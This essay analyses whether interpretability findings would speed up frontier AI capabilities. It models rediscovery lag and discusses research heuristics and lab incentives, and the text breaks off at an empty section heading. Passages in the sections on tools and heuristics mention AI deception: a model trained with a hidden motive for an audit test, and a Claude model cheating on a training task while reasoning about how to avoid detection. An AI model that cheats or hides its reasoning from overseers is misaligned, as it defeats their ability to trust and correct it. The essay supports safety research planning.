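# Would frontier AI labs find interpretability's capability insights without safety researchers?

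## Interpretability findings that could also strengthen models

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks represent information and compute their outputs. A network like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, which an automatic training process gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. Developers do not write the procedure that the trained network follows and cannot simply read it from the numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. Some look for where a network represents a particular fact or concept. Others do more detailed work, called mechanistic interpretability, tracing the steps by which a network adds two numbers or completes a rhyme.

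Many interpretability researchers do their work for the sake of safety. A developer who could inspect a model's reasoning might catch a model that behaves well only when tested. But people who understand a machine can usually improve it too, and some interpretability results could make models more capable, or equally capable at lower cost. Such a result is a capability-relevant finding, and the capability gains that follow from safety research are called spillover. The most likely beneficiaries are frontier capabilities teams, which work to make the next models stronger or cheaper at leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These teams are well funded and look for improvements full-time, so a safety researcher who worries about spillover has to ask whether they would have made the same finding without her.

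### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called its embedding. A series of layers then updates each list, with each layer adding its result to the total so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's total into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes while processing text are its activations.

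Each layer has two parts. One works on every token's list separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens using several attention heads side by side. From each token's residual stream, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key what kind of information the token contains, and the value the information that gets passed on. The head multiplies the current token's query with that token's own key and with the key of every earlier token, which gives one score per pair. It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The standard conversion, softmax, raises the constant *e* to each score and divides by the total. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09,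 so the head's output consists mostly of the first token's value.

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to give weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. A head also compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This quadratic growth is why people keep looking for substitutes for attention that need less computation.

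### Three routes from understanding to capability

In 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three routes by which interpretability could raise capabilities. The shortest route is direct insight, where the research itself reveals a change that improves models. At the time they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

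Interpretability has already led to small, narrow capability gains in arithmetic. Language models tend to store numbers in a wave pattern, with the entries in a number's embedding rising and falling at regular periods as the number goes up. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe, a small model trained to read one kind of information from a larger model's internals, that takes this pattern into account. The probe recovered numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of three model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Where it failed on a number, the language model often got sums wrong, and adjusting embeddings to fit the pattern of the other numbers improved the arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites separate 2025 work in which models learned arithmetic better when researchers hard-coded the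 waves. However, models can evidently do without the pattern, since one of the probed models, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, is good at arithmetic without wave-like embeddings.

The second route is for an interpretability result to give other researchers an idea. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, 2023) quotes Hobbhahn and Chan's example of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) had been a core motivation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who were inspired by that work might have arrived at the same design without it.

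The third route is through tools. If engineers can see what a network has learned, they can try out changes and correct mistakes faster. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into English text, a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the method helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. This is ordinary debugging that improves the product. The people who built the tool work for a frontier developer, so in this case the lab did not need to get the finding from outside.

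The same tool has clear safety uses. Anthropic's researchers trained a hidden motive into a model and asked auditors to uncover it. Auditors who had the tool but not the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. However, the tool takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

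Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that a tool's usefulness for safety and its usefulness for capabilities rise together, because a better tool gives better insights to anyone who uses it. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), similarly argues, against people who dismiss the field as mere analysis, that the best techniques tend to be the ones that can directly improve models. If they are right, safety researchers cannot count on excellent work being useless to a frontier capabilities team.

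### Rules of thumb, and their price

Researchers who worry that interpretability findings could also strengthen models have proposed spillover heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing projects that are unlikely to have this effect, though each heuristic has drawbacks.

The mildest option is to prefer detection methods, such as probes. A probe that flags deception doesn't show an engineer how to build a better network, and Hobbhahn and Chan rated such work as less risky for that reason. But the researcher has to know beforehand what she is looking for and collect labelled examples of it, and the probe's reading doesn't explain how the model got there. Lacking that explanation may be a modest loss in practice. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, counts probes among the safeguards that developers have deployed on frontier models, although the systems it covers guard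 against misuse by people, not misaligned models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with simple methods, including probing, and to design new ones only once those have failed.

The protection is incomplete, however. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire discussed a probe that detects hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Goodfire used the probe's output as a reward signal to train a model to hallucinate less. Balsam and McGrath do not think such techniques are ready for frontier models, but most customers would consider a model that hallucinates less a better model.

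Another rule is to study models' values rather than their plans. Shovelain and Mckernon consider this much safer, since developers could use an understanding of a model's plans to improve its planning. But plans are some of the most useful evidence about whether a model is safe. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cheated on a training task, the natural language autoencoder's output described reasoning about how to avoid detection. A researcher who studied only values would not have been looking for this. Researchers can also check a plan against what the model does next, and they have no comparable test for values. For example, the same tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme before it reached the end of the line, and anyone can check whether the word appears there.

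A stricter rule is to avoid research on architecture and training dynamics, meaning how a network's design affects what it learns and how abilities form during training. Frontier capabilities teams work on these questions themselves, so they could use the findings immediately. Shovelain and Mckernon's main example of an insight with immediate effects, the Chinchilla paper, comes from this area. It showed how model size should grow with available computing power and led directly to a stronger model. The example suits their purpose poorly, because DeepMind, a frontier developer, produced it by comparing training runs without examining the models' internals. The rule also makes it harder to learn where bad motives come from, because a model that learns to deceive does so during training, and researchers who inspect only finished models can't observe that process.

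The final piece of advice is to be warier of more foundational insights. In superposition, for example, a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has separate numbers to hold them. The concepts overlap, which is a large part of why activations are so hard to read. A researcher who worked out how to untangle them might make models far more transparent, but Hobbhahn and Chan imagined that the same breakthrough could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computation. They expected a few findings to matter far more than all the others, for both safety and capabilities, so a researcher who follows this advice gives up her chance at the results that would have justified her career.

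It seems hard to tell in advance which interpretability research will stay too niche to improve capabilities. Shovelain and Mckernon thought Neel Nanda's analysis of a network that performs modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) was so specialised that it was unlikely to have direct applications to capabilities. Two years later, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* cited that analysis as a source for the wave pattern behind its improvement in arithmetic. The gain was slight, and Shovelain and Mckernon had allowed for unforeseen uses.

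### What the labs would do anyway

Whether these heuristics are worth following depends on what frontier capabilities teams would have discovered without safety researchers. At one extreme, the teams would find every useful insight themselves at about the same time, and a safety researcher who follows the heuristics gives up good projects for almost no benefit. At the other, safety researchers would find the insights years earlier, and the heuristics matter a great deal, especially for the best work, which is where insights that nobody else has are likely to come from.

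In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he expected that understanding models deeply enough to make a real difference to safety would lead to serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe. He thought researchers would have to start working in private before that point. He still supported the field, wanted it to grow, and guessed that it was not yet close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. He proposed a network across organisations whose members share results freely and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should target open capabilities research long before interpretability.

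Soares's case for secrecy depends on how soon the labs would reach the same improvements by themselves, which he did not estimate. If they would get there within a few weeks, keeping a finding private achieves very little. One reader replied to Soares that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which might lead capabilities researchers to look to interpretability for ideas. That would make safety researchers' findings more valuable to the labs, and would also give the labs a reason to do the research themselves.

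The pseudonymous writer plex made a more suspicious version of this argument in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024). At its peak, the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget, which plex linked to the fact that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex argued that interpretability is popular for a similar reason, because it lets labs see where a model's internals are inefficient and find "unhobblings", changes that release ability the model already has. As evidence, plex quoted a claim that tests from mechanistic interpretability had informed the design of Hyena, a substitute for attention that needs less compute.

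The history of the space programme supports plex's argument less than it seems to. A commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to modify existing military rockets. If interpretability resembles the space programme in this respect too, the people with the commercial motive already have most of the technology.

Another commenter on plex's post was sceptical, arguing that nobody had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". The commenter would not accept a paper introducing a technique as the main evidence that it works, and by default expected substitutes for attention like Hyena to disappoint. They attributed the field's popularity to its well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most research on aligning very powerful systems lacks. Someone replied by asking how sure the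 commenter was that they would know if interpretability were behind some improvements in training. Somebody else argued that Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning, much as a good linear algebra textbook does, and that the effects were real but almost impossible to trace. The sceptic granted that such influence is hard to attribute, but thought the most important intuitions had come from elsewhere.

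The sceptic and Soares can both be right. The comment is about the record up to 2024, and its author expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, but doubted it would help more than working on capabilities directly. Past findings may have been harmless because they were of no use to the labs, or because they were useful but the labs got the same ideas from other sources. The difference matters to a researcher choosing a project now, because the first protection goes away as the field gets better, while the second may well last.

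## What "found anyway" means: a model of rediscovery

Somebody would find nearly every useful insight eventually. A strong form of this idea is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009). It holds that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding one line of research may bring some capabilities sooner, but people would still obtain the neglected ones, either by an indirect route or once general progress has made the direct route easy. Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false, because a technology might be physically possible but too hard for anyone to develop, or people might simply never develop it.

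Even if the conjecture is true, it is of little use to a safety researcher who worries about spillover, because it doesn't specify when an insight will be found. It applies equally to insights that frontier capabilities teams would reach next month and ones they would reach in 2090. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to predicting the location of a traveller who is hard to place after one hour but will predictably be at her destination after five. Spillover concerns the earlier period, when prediction is hard.

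So "would the labs have found it without her?" should be answered with a length of time. Bostrom later took this view of research in general, in a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). He wrote that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would be, and that its value is the value of having the information in the meantime. Some people already discuss spillover in these terms. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one reader quoted the writer 1a3orn, who imagined that widely used interpretability tools might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years. 1a3orn preferred that world to one without the tools, because people would be able to look inside their models.

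We need to estimate a finding's counterfactual availability, which is how likely frontier capabilities teams would be to have and use the finding without a given safety researcher, and how soon. The rediscovery lag is the time until another group would have reached the finding independently.

### Causing an advance and making a difference to it

A researcher can cause an advance and still change very little. Philosophers met this problem when they tried to define causes as things that make a difference, an approach David Lewis developed in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other sees her pull the trigger and doesn't shoot. She caused the death, but the dictator would have died without her. In another example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle,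 and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

Suppose a safety researcher publishes an insight in March that a lab team would otherwise have had in June. Engineers read her paper, cite it and build the idea into their next model. She caused the improvement in the ordinary sense, but it came three months earlier than it would have without her. Similarly, the researchers who credited Anthropic's work on induction heads gave good evidence that it led to their designs, but no evidence of how much time it saved.

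The encyclopedia also gives Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Intuitively, the rain is a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Spillover speeds things up instead of delaying them, so an interpretability finding might be a cause of some capability arriving early, even if the capability was coming regardless.

Häggström noticed an odd consequence of measuring discoveries by the time they save. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Häggström supposes that the groups worked independently, that the second proof adds nothing to the first, and that everyone else would have needed another ten years. By this measure, each group's work would be worthless because the other group had the result anyway, yet together they would have brought it forward by a decade. He calls the ten years pure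 speculation and the assumption about the second proof plainly false.

The puzzle is less troubling once it is clear who is deciding. A group choosing how to spend its own year should assume the other group will deliver regardless, but a funder deciding whether to support both groups should not. An interpretability researcher choosing a project can count other safety researchers among the people who would find the insight without her, but a community considering a rule for all its members can't, since the rule would stop the others too. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post gave two estimates that could both be right: almost no individual explains even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities, but publishing norms could change the speed of progress by something like 10 per cent.

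### Building the model

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An insight that makes the algorithms more efficient multiplies effective compute by a factor *g*. If the insight cuts the computation needed for a given performance by 30 per cent, *g* is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Even without the insight, frontier effective compute grows by a factor of *r* each year as developers buy chips and improve their algorithms. An insight that multiplies effective compute by *g* therefore saves the *t* years that ordinary growth would take to produce the same gain. Since *r*^*t* = *g*, *t* = ln *g* / ln *r*. For example, if effective compute quadruples every year, an insight that doubles it saves six months.

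A milestone is a capability level whose arrival date matters for safety, such as the ability to do most AI research without human help. The model assumes developers reach the milestone at a fixed amount of effective compute. *H* is the number of years they would need to reach it without the insight.

Now suppose a lab team would have had the insight in use eighteen months from now. Until then, the safety researcher's paper gives developers 1.43 times the effective compute they would otherwise have had. After that, the paper makes no difference, because the lab team's own discovery would have closed the gap in one step, leaving developers with the same chips and algorithms either way. The paper therefore brings forward only milestones that fall before the rediscovery. A milestone three years away arrives on the same day with or without the paper. If the milestone is only one year away, the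 paper brings it forward by the full ln *g* / ln *r* years.

A commenter on Häggström's post gave an example from mathematics with the same structure. Google's original search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. A fifty-year delay in proving the theorem would not have affected Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have.

Nobody knows in advance when a rediscovery will happen, so the model uses a rate, λ (lambda), at which other people discover the insight and bring it into use. If λ is measured per year, the average lag is 1/λ years. The rates of independent discoverers add up, so if lab teams alone would take two years on average and academics alone would take four, the total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 per year, for an average lag of sixteen months. A rediscovery should count toward λ only if the developers on course to reach the milestone first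 use it, so an insight that a trailing lab keeps secret does not contribute. The expected number of rediscoveries before the milestone is λ*H*, and the probability of none is e^(−λ*H*).

The last ingredient is *p*, the probability that frontier developers take up the insight from this researcher at all. Altogether:

**Expected advance of the milestone ≈ *p* × (ln *g* / ln *r*) × e^(−λ*H*)**

The result is approximate because a rediscovery shortly before the milestone cancels only part of the gain. In the cases below, correcting for this would raise the results by at most 7 per cent.

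The formula also shows that the completion conjecture settles little, because it is compatible with any positive λ, however small. If the average lag is a hundred years, someone will certainly rediscover the insight eventually, but a milestone three years away still moves by 97 per cent of the full amount.

### A worked case

*Trends in AI*, regularly updated by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Multiplying five by three gives a growth rate of *r* = 15.

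With *g* = 1.43, *p* = 1 and no rediscovery, the milestone arrives earlier by 0.358 / 2.708 = 0.13 years, or about 48 days. This is the largest shift the insight can produce in the model, and it assumes every relevant developer adopts the insight at once.

Large differences between newer estimates of *r*, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, change the advance little because only the logarithm of *r* enters the formula. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gives the most weight to the falling cost of running models, which differs slightly from the cost of training them. His central figure gives an advance of 52 days, and the ends of his range give 64 and 36 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves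 by a factor of two to six a year, which gives 57 to 38 days.

Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI compute has grown, and that this gets harder as their share rises. The capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew only that fast while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same insight would be worth 65 days.

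Rediscovery matters far more than any of this. The table uses *r* = 15 again and shows the expected advance in days.

| Years to the milestone | Average lag of one year | Average lag of four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 38 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 14 |

These figures are averages over very different outcomes. With a milestone three years away and an average lag of one year, the 2.4-day average combines a 5 per cent chance of moving the milestone by the full 48 days with a 95 per cent chance of hardly moving it. Multiplying by the probability *p* reduces the averages further. If developers take up only one in ten findings of this kind from safety researchers, 2.4 days becomes about six hours.

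Moving capabilities forward by six months, as in 1a3orn's example, would take about four insights of this size if nobody else ever found them. If others would find them after an average of four years, and the milestone is five years away, it would take about thirteen, all available today. Fewer would be needed if some arrived later, because others would have less time to find those before the milestone.

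### Short timelines weaken the argument

If the average lag is one year, moving the milestone from three years away to one year away increases the expected advance from 2.4 to 18 days. If the milestone is close enough, others have almost no time to rediscover anything, and the advance approaches 48 days whatever the lag. Tadepalli mentions experts who think AI systems could take over nearly all AI research in a few years. Someone who agrees with them should put less trust in the claim that the labs would have found it anyway than someone who expects the same milestone in 2045.

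This seems to be the most important practical result of the model, but it depends on why timelines are short. The discount depends on λ*H*, the expected number of rediscoveries, and λ sometimes changes along with *H*. If the milestone is near because it needs less effective compute than people thought, *H* falls, λ stays the same, and the argument gets weaker. If it is near because all research has become twice as fast, developers reach the milestone in half the time but also rediscover insights twice as fast, so λ*H* stays the same. The advance in days would also halve, because any given insight saves half as much waiting when progress is twice as fast.

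### Assumptions about growth and discovery

Algorithmic progress is uneven, but the model treats it as smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains measured at 2023 compute levels (counted in logarithms). Most of the rest comes from the better balance between model size and training data that the Chinchilla paper introduced. Between such changes, effective compute might grow only as fast as compute itself, and the insight in the worked case would be worth 81 days instead of 48.

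An insight's *g* also varies with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the innovations they tested together gave a very small transformer, trained with about 10^15 arithmetic operations, only a 7.9-fold gain over LSTMs. According to Tadepalli, the gains they account for between 2012 and 2023 multiply to almost 7,000-fold when extrapolated to frontier scale. A safety researcher who tries an idea on a small model can therefore badly misjudge its value to a frontier developer.

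The constant rate is also a simplification. It implies that an insight nobody has found for four years is as likely to be found next month as a new one. In practice, many ideas become easy to find once some tool or problem appears, and then several groups find them within months, as the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture suggest. If a lab were certain to be using the insight in exactly one year, a milestone in eleven months would move by the full 48 days and a milestone in three years would not move at all. The formula instead shrinks the shift gradually for later milestones, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know when the lab will start using the insight but will be wrong in most individual cases.

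The adoption lag, the time between a finding becoming available and its use in large models, also matters. If the lag is six months for everyone, the safety researcher's finding has no effect on a milestone less than six months away. For later milestones, the other discoverers have six months less to catch up. With λ = 1 for discovery alone and a milestone one year away, the lag raises the expected advance from 18 to 29 days.

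Uncertainty about λ also raises the estimate. A researcher who thinks the average lag is equally likely to be one year or four should apply the formula to each and average the results, which gives about 13 days for a milestone three years away. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula gives about 7 days. Most of the expected harm comes from the small chance that nobody else is close to the insight.

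The assumption that discoverers are independent fails in several ways, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction. Ten lab teams that read the same papers and follow the same fashions will tend to find and miss the same things, so we can't simply add their rates of discovery. Economists who model research also allow for duplicated effort, and in Tadepalli's model doubling research output can less than double the rate of progress. Later discoverers may also have learned from the earlier one. If a lab team reads a safety researcher's paper and publishes the same idea a year after she did, we can infer little from that date about how long the team would have taken without her. Counting such cases as rediscoveries overstates λ.

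Instead of finding the same insight, other people may find a different one that is just as good. Bostrom's conjecture concerns basic capabilities, which may arrive by a route that makes the original idea unnecessary. Such a substitute cancels the early gain just as a true rediscovery would, so λ should include it. But if the second idea works on top of the first, the early gain remains.

### When early gains compound

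The formula's weakest assumption is that the two histories become identical after a rediscovery. They remain different if the early gain has led to other gains in the meantime. A developer with a more efficient model might earn more and buy more chips, or use the model to speed up its own research. Its engineers can also work on other problems, since they no longer need to make the discovery themselves.

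A little compounding is enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that getting the insight a year early makes effective compute grow sixteenfold in that year instead of fifteenfold, on top of the insight's direct effect. By the time the lab would have made the discovery itself, developers in the history with the paper are still ahead by a factor of 16/15 in effective compute, or about nine days. Unlike the direct gain, this lead remains after the rediscovery. For a milestone three years away, it is almost four times the 2.4 days in the table.

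Revenue is one way this could happen. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic were able to expand their compute so quickly because their revenue and funding grew rapidly. The effect should weaken if those companies come to use most of the world's AI compute, because they would then have to wait for new chips however much they earned.

The feedback through research could be stronger. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or human researchers. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research input at least doubles efficiency, the research output that AI systems produce per unit of compute. His central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of input, just above the threshold of one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier estimates he lists include 0.83 from computer chess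 and 1.89 from language models. An early lead would tend to grow if the value is above one, but below one, progress slows as ideas get harder to find and the lead should fade.

A second condition is that AI systems become able to do new research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be one of the main bottlenecks. The model still suggests that the kind of insight matters. The compute in his feedback loop is used to run trained models, so a finding that reduces the compute needed to run them increases the number of automated researchers a lab can run, while one that reduces only training compute does not do so directly.

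Some of this feedback may already be happening. According to Globaia's summary of estimates by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and including other labs' models lowers the trend to 1.4 times. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers. If that is roughly right, the formula probably understates how much early findings affect distant milestones. But if a finding were rediscovered within a few months, any advantage would still have little time to build up.

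## Who else is looking: lab teams, academics and automated research

The rate λ adds up the contributions of everyone who might find an insight without the safety researcher, and there are many such people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, estimated that perhaps 100,000 people worldwide were doing capabilities research in machine learning, while 300 were working on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. If only 1% of the capabilities researchers ever examined the inside of a network, they would still outnumber all the alignment researchers by more than three to one.

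Headcounts are a poor guide to λ, though, because each way of doing research makes some insights easy to find and others very hard, so even a hundred thousand people can miss an insight if none of them has a reason to look for it.

### Improving a network without understanding it

Much of the progress in capabilities comes from trial and error. An engineer changes one part of a model's design or training recipe, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares how well they predict text. If the change still helps at larger sizes, it can go into the next big model, even if no one can explain why it works.

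One defender of interpretability, in an online discussion of safety work at AI companies, argued that useful capabilities insights have rarely come from studying a network's inner workings. Chinchilla, for example, corrected a mistake in an earlier paper's method for deciding how much data to train on. The practice of shrinking training updates over the course of a run is decades old and rests on intuitions about much simpler optimisation problems. The transformer came from thinking about where computer hardware was heading and how to do as much work as possible in parallel. The commenter compared close study of a network's internals to trying to improve an economy by befriending random citizens. A government would learn something, but would do better to study how the economy responds to interest rates. The commenter could not discuss current examples, so the evidence is all historical.

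Trial and error is good at finding changes that somebody would think to try and that help on their own, but worse at finding changes that only work together. Testing twenty possible changes one at a time takes twenty training runs, testing every pair takes another 190, and testing every combination takes about a million. Someone who understood why two of the changes need each other could test that pair first, which might put an interpretability researcher years ahead. Trial and error on small models also understates the benefit of ideas that help mainly at scale, like the switch to transformers. Labs can run larger tests than anyone else, but not for every idea.

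In automated architecture search, a program assembles designs from a menu of operations, trains each one briefly, and makes variations on the best. Google's Primer, a more efficient transformer, came out of such a search. The program will try combinations that an engineer would dismiss, but it can't find a design that the menu doesn't allow, and brief training favours designs that learn quickly at the start. The search also doesn't show why the best design works, so engineers still have to work out which of its features matter.

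Engineers also learn about networks when something goes wrong. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe monitoring large training runs as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. If a model's errors suddenly jump, or some activations grow too large for the chip's number format, engineers have to look inside the network whether or not they care about interpretability. They can find oddities this way, such as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention without being relevant. Debugging quickly finds problems that crash a run or visibly raise its cost, but it misses waste that has no symptoms. For example, a network could make poor use of a third of its layers and still train smoothly.

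### Academics with no safety motive

University researchers can look for such waste out of curiosity. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, encouraged them to in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that interpretability has the flavour of basic science and that many parts of it don't need huge computational resources.

He also gave an example of several groups finding the same thing. Superposition had held up Anthropic's researchers for some time when they discovered, "in parallel with others", that a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, could help. It re-expresses a network's activations as combinations of a much larger set of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at once. We would expect a short rediscovery lag in a case like this, because many people knew about the problem and the solution was already available in another field. An insight into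 a question nobody has asked yet could take much longer to rediscover.

Academics mostly can't test whether a finding holds in a frontier model. They also publish so much that lab teams may take a long time to try a useful result, and that delay matters at least as much as the date of discovery.

These academics could start working on the same topics as safety researchers. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who had students at the University of Melbourne, wrote that colleagues were already publishing stacks of papers that safety researchers might call capabilities work. The commenter said that, if persuaded to take up interpretability, these colleagues would do it because it was interesting or prestigious, and would gravitate towards topics useful for both safety and capabilities. The commenter thought this would still be an improvement on their current work. Such a shift would also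 raise λ for interpretability insights, since more people would be looking in the same places as the safety researchers.

### Interpretability teams inside the labs

A lab's own interpretability team is the most likely to find what an outside interpretability researcher would find. It uses similar methods, has access to frontier models, and can tell the capabilities team about a result without publishing it. Anthropic made interpretability central to its plans when it was founded, and Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had some interpretability efforts, though he urged them to do more. Such a team's contribution to λ depends partly on what it chooses to study, and therefore on its incentives.

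Commenters under Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether Anthropic's team is under pressure to help with capabilities. One guessed that it was under a lot of pressure, because in their experience an organisation's incentives predict behaviour better than one team's intentions. They thought that claims of a team working towards totally different goals from the rest of its company have a bad track record, unless the team is very independent and mostly remote. Another commenter said they would be somewhat surprised if managers were choosing research directions or setting targets with capabilities in mind. They thought the team probably had almost complete autonomy, and that the company influenced its work mostly through hiring and culture.

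The first commenter then described a milder pressure. Researchers want the people around them to be excited about their work, and the commenter thought people at Anthropic were most excited by work with a fairly direct connection to capabilities. In the commenter's view, this was probably not the main pressure on the team, but it was likely substantial. Someone else thought the team would love to make networks much better understood without making them any smarter, but that possible capability gains were surely part of the company's reason for supporting the team.

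By this stage the two sides nearly agreed, because wanting to impress your colleagues is a large part of how a company's culture influences you. Neither offered evidence from inside the team. The motive also matters less for λ than you might think from their argument. Researchers who only care about safety can still find a capability improvement by accident, and they work for the same company as the people who would use it. Pressure would make them look for improvements more often.

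The evidence about OpenAI is second-hand. In an online discussion, one commenter claimed that safety teams at most labs exist mainly to reassure the public and to reduce the kinds of disobedience that make models less useful. Another replied that this was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI. The first commenter answered that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had recently said the company was heavily biased towards work that also increases capabilities. The commenter was paraphrasing Gao to support an argument, and the remark concerns safety work in general. If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's safety researchers are more likely than outsiders to find results relevant to capabilities, because the company prefers projects that could produce them.

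A company could have this effect without giving anyone an order. Another commenter described how an employer can keep proposing borderline projects until a safety researcher asks whether she can be sure the work will never help safety, when she should be asking how much it is likely to help. Some researchers would also accept some spillover as part of a bargain. One defender of safety work at labs imagined capabilities teams giving up a few per cent of their compute for alignment research, and alignment researchers perhaps letting their work make models very slightly better in return, as long as it didn't save the capabilities teams much time.

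Some commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* thought that labs benefit more from interpretability researchers than from their findings. One argued that mechanistic interpretability teaches ordinary machine learning engineering skills better than other alignment research does, so labs like to sponsor junior positions in it and expect some recruits to move to capabilities work. Another doubted that anyone hiring for interpretability at Google DeepMind thinks this way, but found it plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. The second commenter also guessed that direct commercial benefits account for less than half of the funding for lab staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. If the career argument is right, an interpretability researcher who moves to capabilities also brings a habit of looking inside networks, which raises λ even if she had found nothing useful before.

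*OpenAI mojo* takes this further. It argues that if safety research has often helped capabilities, a company that wants capabilities should hire safety researchers, and companies that have purged theirs are sacrificing future progress. On this view, the labs would not find everything anyway, because some of them have got rid of the people who would have found it.

Relying on other labs' safety staff to make the same discovery creates another problem. *What just happened?*, by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, recounts how self-described alignment researchers scaled up language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and then trained them on human feedback. The author expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by thinking that someone else would do it if they didn't. But the most likely candidates were also nominally motivated by alignment, and were telling themselves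 the same thing. Häggström's two groups of mathematicians had the same problem. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore counts towards λ for an outside researcher choosing her own project, but not for someone proposing a norm that the team would also follow.

The history in *What just happened?* is mostly about scaling and human feedback, which had obvious commercial uses. The author makes an exception for the early work of Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team, calling it scientifically valuable.

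### What labs use interpretability for

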